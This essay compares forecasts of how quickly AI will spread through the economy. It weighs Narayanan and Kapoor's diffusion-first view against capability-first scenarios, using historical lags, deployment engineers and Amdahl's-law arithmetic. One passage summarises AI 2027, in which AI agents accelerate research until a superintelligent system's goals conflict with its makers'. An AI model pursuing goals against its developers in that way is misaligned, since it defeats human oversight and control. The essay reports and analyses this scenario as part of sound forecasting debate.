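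The evidence is strongest for writing software. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code has written about 90% of its own code. This case is unusually favourable because the product is new and the people working on it know the tool better than almost anyone. A bank whose payment system dates from the 1980s has a harder job. Writing 90% of the code with AI also doesn't save 90% of the time, because people still have to decide what the code should do.

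In the clearest descriptions of finding uses for AI, redesigning work and training staff, people do these jobs. OpenAI's engineers probably use AI for much of their work, but the company does not say how much.

Other AI suppliers are sending engineers to their customers too. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, started a team for this in June (Dotson, 2026, *AWS launches forward-deployed engineering team to speed enterprise agentic AI adoption*). TechRadar's *Who really needs Forward Deployed Engineers around AI?* puts the investment at $1 billion and the planned number of engineers in the thousands. In July OpenAI's deployment business agreed to buy a second firm, bringing its own engineers into the hundreds (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope*). In October, *Thousands of specialized engineers deployed by AWS, Anthropic* (Hale, 2026) described the aim as proving that AI is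 worth the investment.

The industry calls these people "forward-deployed engineers", a role that began at the software company Palantir. *Forward-deployed engineer* (Rijo, 2026) cites figures from the job site Indeed showing that advertisements for them rose by over 800% in nine months of 2025, probably from a small base.

This hiring suggests that deployment labour is scarce, and AI companies evidently think the shortage is holding back sales. But it weakens the case that AI can already supply that labour, because the companies would have less need to hire so many people if their agents could do most of a deployment alone. Hiring could rise even as agents took over most of the work, though, if AI made each engineer so productive that many more projects became worthwhile. If engineer-hours per project were falling quickly for projects of similar difficulty, agents would probably be taking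 over, however many engineers the industry employed.

### How much time could AI save?

Suppose AI can speed up a share *s* of a lag that would otherwise last *T* years, and makes that share *k* times faster. The rest takes as long as before, so:

New lag = *T* × [(1 − *s*) + *s* ÷ *k*]

If the lag is 20 years and AI speeds up 70% of it tenfold, the new lag is 20 × (0.3 + 0.07) = 7.4 years. Even if AI made that 70% instant, the other 30% would still take 6 years. Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program will run when only part of it speeds up.

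The next table shows the new lag, in years, for other values. The original lag is 20 years throughout.

| Share that AI can speed up | 3 times faster | 10 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13.3 | 11.0 | 10.0 |
| 70% | 10.7 | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| 90% | 8.0 | 3.8 | 2.0 |

Once AI is ten times faster than people at its share of the work, making it faster still shortens the lag only a little. In the middle row, going from ten times faster to instant saves 1.4 years, while raising AI's share of the work from 70% to 90% at the tenfold speed saves 3.6. Which tasks AI can take on therefore matters more to a forecast than how fast it does them.

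All the numbers in the example are illustrative. In the 91 computer projects that Brynjolfsson and Hitt studied, 71% of the initial cost went on things other than hardware and software. That is close to the example's 0.7, but it is a share of cost, not time. It also includes hours employees spent in training, which a better tutor could reduce, but probably not by a factor of ten.

The formula assumes the stages happen one after another. Suppose a hospital needs 14 months to build a system and 12 months to get it approved. If approval starts only when the system is finished, the project takes 26 months, and building ten times faster cuts this to 13.4 months. If both start on the same day, the project takes 14 months, and the same speed-up cuts it only to 12, because the hospital still has to wait for approval.

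Across the economy, businesses may also have to queue for deployment engineers. If a team of five engineers needs six months for each project, the 150 people OpenAI gained from Tomoro could finish 60 projects a year. At that rate, they would need about 33 years to do one project at each of the roughly 2,000 businesses that the Deployment Company's partners sponsor. If agents let one engineer do the work of five, the same 150 people could finish 300 projects a year and reach every business in under seven years, although each project would still take six months. OpenAI has hired more engineers since and isn't the only supplier, so the real queue is shorter. But agents that let each engineer handle more projects could speed up diffusion considerably, even if no single project went any faster.

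### New firms instead of old ones

Much of the gain from electric power came through new factories in the 1920s, and AI could spread in a similar way. A company that starts with AI has no old procedures to replace and no staff to retrain. If it can charge less, its rivals have to change or lose customers. The argument in *The real AI deploys itself* depends on this pressure persuading managers to use AI when they would otherwise prefer to deal with people.

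But new firms take time to grow. If a newcomer has 1% of a market of constant size and its sales grow by 50% a year, it needs almost ten years to reach half the market. Very few firms grow that fast for that long. A group of newcomers could reach that share sooner, but established companies can buy the same AI models, so newcomers have an advantage only until the older firms reorganise or buy the newcomers.

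New firms can probably enter most easily in software, translation and marketing, where they need little equipment and customers can try a new supplier for a single job. Entry is harder in banking, insurance, medicine and law, because firms or their staff need licences and customers care about a long record. Electricity and railway companies own networks that a newcomer can't cheaply copy. A more efficient competitor rarely forces a public school or government office to close. AI can make a business much cheaper to run without removing any of these barriers.

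*The real AI deploys itself* cites Uber as evidence that legal barriers can give way. Uber broke local rules to expand quickly, and by the time its opponents had organised, its customers did not want to lose it. This is a fair warning against assuming that regulated industries are safe from disruption. But Uber's drivers brought their own cars, and passengers could judge the service after one trip. Patients can't judge a diagnosis that way, and an unlicensed hospital would find it much harder to win public loyalty before the authorities closed it.

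Buying a company and reorganising it may be quicker than growing a new one. OpenAI's partners in the Deployment Company include private equity firms, which buy businesses to reorganise and resell them. Parekh (2026), in *Frontier Labs' FDE Armies Battle for the Enterprise*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report on a similar venture, Ode, which Anthropic formed with the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman and which has about 160 engineers. A private equity owner can order a redesign and replace managers who resist. The result will probably depend on how well the new owner manages, as it did in the British workplaces that foreign multinationals took over.

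### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Patel is also one of the better critics of the idea that today's AI can deploy itself. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem that a model could easily learn. Patel objects that it isn't worth training a model on how one laboratory prepares its slides, and then training it again for the next small task. Most jobs involve a great many such tasks, and a human assistant learns each one from a few words of correction.

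In December 2025 Patel thought AI had no reliable way to learn like this, and that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years. He and the economists who expect long lags agree that progress will be slow for now, but he expects AI to spread very quickly once it can learn on the job, and they do not. He argues that capability is the obstacle because AI companies earned only about a ten-thousandth of what the world pays its knowledge workers. This is weak evidence, because revenue would also be low if customers were slow to buy a capable product. AI companies have also grown quickly since he wrote.

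AI has one clear advantage here, because copies can share what they learn. Once an agent has worked out the quirks of a common hospital records system, other agents could use that knowledge at every hospital that has the system. Patel expects diminishing returns, with the first thousand AI consultants learning much more from their assignments than the next thousand. Sharing should speed up deployment where firms have the same problems, but it won't help with knowledge peculiar to one firm, and some customers will refuse to let an AI supplier reuse what its agents learned from them.

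Firms also differ in how much they have written down. UCLA Anderson Review's *Your Remote Job May Help AI Replace You* describes a working paper by Gregor Schubert, which finds that companies that embraced remote work early are adopting AI faster than others and relying less on new remote hires. A likely reason is that remote work moves instructions, files and conversations online, where an AI system can read them. It may also be that companies that are good with technology adopt both remote work and AI early. Still, the finding fits the drop-in worker argument well, and suggests the argument applies to some firms much sooner than to others.

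### Approval and calendar time

The article that *KI ist anders* quotes gives the example of a hospital that wants to use AI for diagnosis. The hospital has to retrain its staff, change its clinical routines, get regulatory clearance and settle who is liable for mistakes. AI can draft the documents for all of this, but a person or an institution has to accept the responsibility, and will usually want to check the work first.

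Some evidence takes a fixed amount of time to collect. If a regulator wants to know how many patients are alive five years after a treatment, the trial lasts at least five years. Suppose the company also needs a year to prepare and the regulator needs a year to review the results. Making the preparation and review ten times faster cuts the total from 7 years to 5.2. Most uses of AI need no such trial, but ordinary businesses face milder versions of the problem. An accounting firm can't see how a new system handles a real year-end until the year ends. The firm can test the system on last year's accounts, which helps, but clients and rules may have changed since then.

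Regulators could also use AI to read applications and spot weak evidence. This would not shorten queues if the number of applications grew even faster. Suppose an agency receives 100 applications a year and has the capacity to review exactly that many. If AI doubles its capacity to 200 but makes applications so easy to write that it receives 300, its backlog grows by 100 a year. AI might also help regulators predict long-term results from early ones and so accept shorter trials, but regulators would still have to decide how much added risk to accept for a faster approval.

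*The real AI deploys itself* suggests that AI companies could use persuasive AI to resist regulation or find ways around it. Their opponents could also use AI to draft objections, find violations and organise campaigns, so cheap expert labour can add delays as well as remove them. The essay acknowledges this but predicts that AI companies will win because they get their own technology first. That head start is worth less if they sell the same models to everyone soon afterwards. Aschenbrenner is more cautious on this point than some who use his phrase, and accepts that regulation or social choices could easily slow the use of AI in medicine and law.

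### People with something to lose

An AI system might learn a job as a new employee does, by watching experienced staff and asking them questions. But the staff may suspect that they are training their replacement, and can be slow, vague or unavailable. Managers can also have reasons to delay, especially if their pay and standing depend on how many people they supervise. Habit can cause delay too. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog complains of still having to sign documents in pen and fax them, four decades after the organisations involved adopted email.

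In a 2026 interview, Dario Amodei, who sells AI to businesses, disagreed with Dwarkesh Patel's suggestion that diffusion is just an excuse. He said that a supplier has to win over a customer in several stages, and that buying procedures take time even when the customer shortens them. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a blog post about the interview, strongly agrees, noting that Claude Code is easy to install and the hard part is getting people to try it. Amodei has an obvious interest in predicting fast adoption, so his caution deserves some weight.

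Competition is the usual answer to these obstacles, and in many markets it is a good one. Firms can also offer staff a share of the gains or promise not to dismiss them. AI salespeople will probably help less than *The real AI deploys itself* supposes, because a hospital director who hears from a hundred of them in a week has no more time to decide.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies differently, arguing that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about AI. That is a reasonable objection to inferring from slow adoption that AI is unimpressive, but it doesn't help predict when productivity will rise, because that depends on the institutions. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) likewise doubts that any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

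### Which delays would disappear?

The claim that past lags were mostly caused by a shortage of expert labour is too strong. It hardly applies to steam, where the main obstacle was the engine itself, which better deployment would not have improved.

Plentiful expert labour would have removed some of the obstacles to adopting electric power. It would have helped toolmakers redesign their machines and architects plan single-storey factories. It would not have given the country cheap electricity, and most of the old factories still worked. But whether a working factory is worth replacing also depends partly on the cost of labour. In the invented example of the steam-powered factory, the owner kept the old factory because its cost was $90 per unit of output, compared with $95 for a new electric one. If cheaper design and planning had cut the new factory's cost by $6 per unit, the owner would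 have switched.

Computers fit the argument best because firms needed so much programming, redesign and training to use them well. AI could probably have shortened that work a good deal, but more consultants would have done little to increase the small number of computers in use.

In a firm that keeps its records online and has no special regulator, most of the delay in putting AI to good use comes from work that AI may soon be able to do or from decisions that managers could make quickly if they wanted to, so a lag of a few years is plausible. Hospitals and banks also have to wait for approvals and settle who is liable, and manufacturers have to replace machines that may last for decades, so the older precedents are still useful guides in those industries.

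Managers could be the obstacle almost anywhere, as they seem to have been in Europe during the American computer boom. An AI consultant could have recommended American management practices to a European firm very cheaply, but the firm's managers would still have had to adopt them.

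## How do writers of AI scenarios use these precedents?

*AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025 by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, is the best-known account of AI's future that emphasizes slow diffusion. They compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be profound but to take decades, because managers, regulators and working habits change slowly. They call this their median outcome and attach no probabilities to it.

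### From Edison's power station to AI

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that limits slow AI at each stage between the laboratory and the economy. The table combines the limits in Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk with the main evidence from their essay.

| Stage | What slows it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of new methods | Researchers crowd around popular ideas | The field neglected neural networks for decades |
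| Innovation, or making products | A system that can do a task may not do it reliably | Self-driving cars took more than two decades |
| Early adoption | People have to learn what a tool is good for, and whether it is safe | Many people have tried generative AI, but most use it for few hours |
| Adaptation | Firms, laws and norms have to change | Factories had to redesign their layout around electric power |

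The estimate of decades comes mostly from the last row. Narayanan and Kapoor, citing Paul David, put the productivity gains from electricity nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station. The same lag counted from ChatGPT's release would end around 2060, though other starting dates are just as defensible. A late 2024 post on their blog used a shorter precedent, the web. Its technology had mostly settled by the mid-1990s, but web applications took another decade or two to reach their potential. The post therefore suggested that products making full use of 2024's AI models might take a decade or more to build.

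Applying these historical waits to AI requires two judgements. One is that people and organisations adapt no faster than they used to. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a study which found that 40% of American adults had adopted generative AI within two years of its mass-market release, compared with 20% for personal computers after three years. They object that the comparison leaves out hours of use and the high price of a computer, and say that AI may have spread more slowly than computers did. Their objection is fair, but it shows only that the speed of AI adoption is uncertain.

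The other judgement is that better AI won't speed up adaptation, because the obstacles lie outside the AI systems. An example in Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) suggests that this is only partly true. Almost a year after ChatGPT began to offer "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, less than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. Then OpenAI released GPT-5, which picks a suitable model automatically. Users no longer had to change their habits to get a thinking model, and use of these models rose sharply.

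The electricity precedent also fits AI less closely than the essay implies. Narayanan and Kapoor write that dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics" for nearly 40 years, but much of that time passed before most factories had electric motors. A firm buying an AI subscription doesn't face that delay, so the precedent is more relevant to what happens after a firm adopts AI.

### High-stakes uses

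Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are costly, and they cite evidence from AI itself. With colleagues, they had listed about 50 uses of software to predict what will happen to individuals, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime or a child will be maltreated. Most of the systems used simple statistical techniques that were decades old. More complex methods such as random forests were rare, and none used transformers. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that in such uses the spread of AI lags decades behind innovation, largely because complex models are hard to test for every situation that might arise.

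They illustrate the danger with a tool from Epic, a hospital software company. The tool predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed very accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. This is an excellent sign of sepsis in old records, because doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics, but a warning is useful on a real ward only if it comes before the doctor has recognized the condition.

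The sepsis case is a good reason for caution, but the list of 50 uses is weaker evidence of a long lag. Transformers were only eight years old when the essay appeared, so their absence from the list can't show a delay of decades. Random forests, which date from 2001, are a better example. Even so, public agencies may have kept the older methods because the newer ones were little better at predicting people's lives, rather than because adoption takes decades.

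Surveys of doctors fit the prediction better. According to the guide, most American doctors were using AI, often for routine work such as transcribing dictated notes, but the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. These figures are now old, and AI use has spread faster in other skilled work. Bick and colleagues' survey found AI far more common in legal research than in prescribing treatments. A scenario that gives all high-stakes work the same long lag would probably overestimate the lag in law.

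### Late is not the same as gradual

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI's effects will be both slow and gradual, but a long average lag makes change gradual only if the lag differs between industries. If a far more capable kind of AI appeared in 2028 and every industry needed exactly 15 years to make use of it, nothing would change until 2043, when every industry would change at once. If the lags were spread evenly between 5 and 25 years, the average would still be 15, but 5% of industries would change each year from 2033 to 2053.

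Narayanan and Kapoor do expect the timing of AI's gains to differ between industries, but electric power, their main precedent, offers less support for this. The productivity gains in American factories came late, then reached nearly every major industry within one decade, the 1920s. Electric power is therefore a better precedent for late change than for gradual change. Institutions planning for AI may still have to cope with a very fast decade after 30 quiet years.

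Narayanan and Kapoor also expect gradual change because they doubt that useful capabilities will jump suddenly. AlphaZero, a game-playing system from Google DeepMind, taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars also improved their systems through repeated practice, but each round took place on real roads, and safety limited how quickly they could scale up. Narayanan and Kapoor think most valuable work is more like driving. On this view, slow adoption also slows innovation, because developers can't improve a product much until people use it.

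### How the position has changed

Five months after the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their thesis in the guide as a claim about cause and effect: AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when researchers develop it, so society has many chances to influence the outcome. They called this "almost tautological" and "a very weak claim". They also said that news about AI models, whether a disappointing release or a breakthrough, should not change anyone's view of the thesis.

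When writers of capability-first scenarios asked them what 2027 would look like, they answered that it would be much like 2025. They declined to describe 2035 or 2045, saying that human choices could still lead to radically different futures. They also argued that recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research and each model helps build a better one, would not lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles are external. In a footnote, though, they accepted that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if recursive self-improvement happened.

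By July 2026 Narayanan had made that exception part of his main claim. In a lecture at a machine-learning conference, he said that the framework was correct and useful "unless and until" a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, made AI's future effects very different from its past ones. He wasn't "losing sleep" over that possibility, though. The original essay had presented the argument as valid no matter how fast AI methods improved.

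In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a non-profit research group, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. STABL plans to measure both progress towards recursive self-improvement and the pace of diffusion. Its founders expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they say the pace of social change will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in capabilities. This claim doesn't imply any particular number of years.

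STABL's founders also treat bottlenecks as problems to work on. One of their examples is drug development, where AI may find promising drugs quickly but clinical trials take years. They criticise people who predict rapid cures and ignore the trials, and also people who point to the trials without asking how to speed them up. They want to know whether software simulations or different regulatory procedures could make testing faster. If such changes succeed, forecasts based on past lags will be too slow. The newer position is easier to defend than the original one, but it doesn't give forecasters a date.

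### National power and government planning

Narayanan and Kapoor name the political scientist Jeffrey Ding as an influence. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding uses the history of diffusion to argue that a country gains a lasting economic lead more by spreading a general-purpose technology through many industries than by inventing it first. In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States spread machine tools and the methods that went with them more widely, helped by broad training in engineering.

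Ding's argument about who gains from AI does not depend on a particular date for AI, but it holds only if diffusion is slow enough, and depends enough on local skills, for countries to differ. If AI agents could do most of the work of deployment everywhere at once, a country's supply of trained engineers would matter much less.

Governments have treated the speed of adoption as an uncertainty in their planning. The British Government Office for Science built its 2023 scenarios for 2030 from five uncertainties, one of which was how much people would use AI and who would use it. In a scenario called "AI Disappoints", many businesses struggle to use AI well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also separates the speed of adoption from the speed of technical progress. This is a useful precaution because it stops planners from assuming that a better model will immediately change the economy.

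The two speeds are linked, however. Narayanan and Kapoor think slow adoption holds back capabilities, because products improve through use. Capability-first writers think better AI speeds up adoption, because it can do more of the work of fitting itself into a firm. If either side is right, planners should give less weight to scenarios in which one speed is high and the other stays low for decades. STABL's founders also use a chart with two axes, but theirs sorts opinions by how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the bottlenecks. They place themselves high on both.

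### The capability-first reply

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025), published two weeks before *AI as Normal Technology*, is a story in which AI agents speed up AI research until, by the end of 2027, there is a superintelligent system whose goals conflict with those of its makers.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, disputes six of their theses, beginning with the claim that advanced AI will be slow to diffuse. But the group's main disagreement is about whether the precedents apply at all. It expects recursive self-improvement to begin within 2 to 10 years and to produce models so capable that any estimate of what AI can't do becomes "moot". The group can accept everything economic historians say about electric motors and still doubt that it applies to AI, because electric motors did not design their successors.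 The journalist Thompson (2026) similarly notes in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that cars changed the world but did not turn themselves into fighter jets.

The *AI 2027* scenario also requires very little diffusion at first, because the only organisation that has to adopt AI research agents is the company that makes them. That company already has the computers and staff who know the tools, and it doesn't need approval from a hospital board or a bank regulator. Narayanan said in the July lecture that software engineers and AI researchers were having to adapt to AI before other professions. If AI research changes first, slow adoption elsewhere would do little to delay self-improvement.

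Steve Newman compares two views of AI progress in *Lab vs. Life*. In *AI 2027*, a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation, much as AlphaZero learned chess. In Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, progress depends on repeated use in the real world, as it did for self-driving cars. Newman thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's case comes down to "one prediction and one choice". The prediction is that there is no fast path to AI so general and intelligent that it breaks the pattern of earlier technologies, and the choice is that people will keep humans in charge and not skimp on safety. Past adoption lags are some evidence for the prediction but little help in judging whether companies under competitive pressure will make that choice.

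The dispute depends heavily on whether AI research is more like chess or driving. Much of it resembles chess, because researchers can train a model, measure its score and try again without waiting for customers. Choosing a question worth asking and deciding what a result means are harder to practise this way. Kapoor and colleagues think the gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks is growing. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by AI agents. Companies have since released stronger models, and the group plans to repeat the tests regularly.

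*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the *AI 2027* team, describes what the team thinks should happen. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the United States and China agree in the scenario to ban runaway self-improvement, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Thomas Larsen, a team member, saying that the plan would spread the development over "maybe a decade or so" rather than a single year. The delay comes from a treaty, and slow adoption plays little part in it.

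Rodriguez and Cox add that even this slower future has "economic growth roughly doubling every year". This could mean that the size of the economy doubles each year or that its growth rate does, but either would be far outside historical experience. During the surge of the 1920s, output per hour in American factories grew at a rate that would double it in almost 13 years.

The table shows how little these writers agree on what to take from history.

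| Writers | Precedent | Date or rate |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | Electric power | Nearly 40 years from the first power station to the gains |
| Their blog, late 2024 | The web | One or two decades from settled technology to mature products |
| STABL's founders, 2026 | General-purpose technologies as a class | No number of years |
| Ding, 2024 | Earlier industrial revolutions | Who gains, not when |
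| AI Futures Project | None that it considers close enough | 2 to 10 years until self-improvement, from its own forecasts |

### Harm without adoption

Slow economic change would not protect people from criminals or terrorists. If 100 million people can use a powerful model and one in a million of them wants to do serious damage, there are 100 dangerous users, even if no company has yet reorganised around the model.

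Narayanan and Kapoor accept this. In May 2026 they replied to Thompson, who agreed with them about jobs but was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons, that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their argument about misuse is separate and depends on whether a given capability helps attackers more than defenders. They want governments to invest in resilience, meaning many layers of defence spread across society, so that no single failure is catastrophic.

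They reject strict limits on who may have advanced AI, partly because nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, while AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck. They think hostile states can match the best models within months.

Most defenders, however, are organisations. A hospital or a water company has to find the money, replace old systems and train its staff before it can use AI to protect itself, while an attacker only needs an account. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that institutions change slowly, these weaknesses could remain for years, and slow diffusion would make misuse more dangerous. They recognise part of this problem. They complain that governments have been reluctant to pay for resilience, and they see some value in testing models before release because it could give defenders time to prepare.

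They also leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and unusual pressures. A diffusion-first scenario of the economy can therefore include sudden harm from attackers, but it makes no definite predictions about war.

### Could the prediction fail?

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that they had tried to make predictions that could test whether AI was behaving like a normal technology. This is hard to reconcile with their later description of the thesis as almost tautological. If the thesis is only that deployment comes between an invention and its effects, no event could refute it. The claim that large effects will take decades could be proved wrong, for example if AI took over most office work by 2030.

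So far the economic evidence supports them. In May 2026, three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT, Thompson noted that American GDP growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. Productivity growth has not clearly accelerated since the release. Radiology is a particularly good case because there are ten years of evidence. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Thompson reports that radiologists' employment and wages are still rising, and Narayanan notes in his slides that this doesn't seem to be due to any identified ability at which radiologists beat AI.

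But this evidence does little to separate the two views, because capability-first writers expect the largest effects only after AI has automated research. Suppose ordinary growth through 2026 had a 95% chance under the diffusion-first view and an 85% chance under the capability-first view. Someone who began with even odds between them should now put the probability of the diffusion-first view at about 53%.

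The essay's claims about software have held up less well. In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's effect on real-world software engineering appeared modest, and that unreliability was a major barrier to useful agents. By February 2026 METR had concluded that newer models made developers meaningfully faster. In May, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues examined Google's announcement that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. They objected that the prompt was thousands of lines long, and that Google had not released the code, so nobody could check how much the agents had copied. But they accepted the project as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

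Their standard reply is that the thesis never depended on AI progress stalling. That is true of their argument about old institutions, but they also argue that AI will need human supervision and will not greatly surpass people in most real-world work, which are claims about capability. These claims get weaker each time agents become more reliable, even if hospitals still change slowly.

They make two unusually specific predictions: AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think the best human forecasters are already almost as accurate as the randomness of events allows.

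A contest could test the forecasting claim, but its rules would matter. The guide explains that better AI can also raise human performance, because people use AI as a tool. A human team could match any AI system by copying its answers. A fairer test would compare a trained team that has access to an AI system with the same system working alone. If the people added nothing, as they now add almost nothing in chess, the prediction would have failed in substance.

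Persuasion is harder to test, because researchers can't ethically talk people into seriously harming themselves. In one study that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, participants could lose at most a £20 bonus, by giving it to charity. People often give to charity anyway, so the result is weak evidence about dangerous persuasion.

Scenario writers' past record gives some support to both sides. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published a description of how the world might look in 2026. According to the guide, its technical predictions proved "eerily accurate", but its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo himself conceded. The errors about society are a good reason to doubt detailed forecasts of how society will respond to AI. The technical success is a reason to take Kokotajlo's group seriously on recursive self-improvement, which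 is mainly a technical forecast, although a single success is limited evidence.

The two groups have tried to narrow their differences. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, says that the *AI 2027* team expects radical change within a decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual, year-on-year economic growth. According to an AI-generated abstract of the article, both groups expect AI's economic impact to be comparable to the internet's, but they also expect AI systems to still fail at some routine tasks, and be unsuitable where very high reliability is essential, through at least 2029. If the abstract is accurate, some of the *AI 2027* team have since become less sure about these limits. A year later, Lifland and colleagues gave at least a 35% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.
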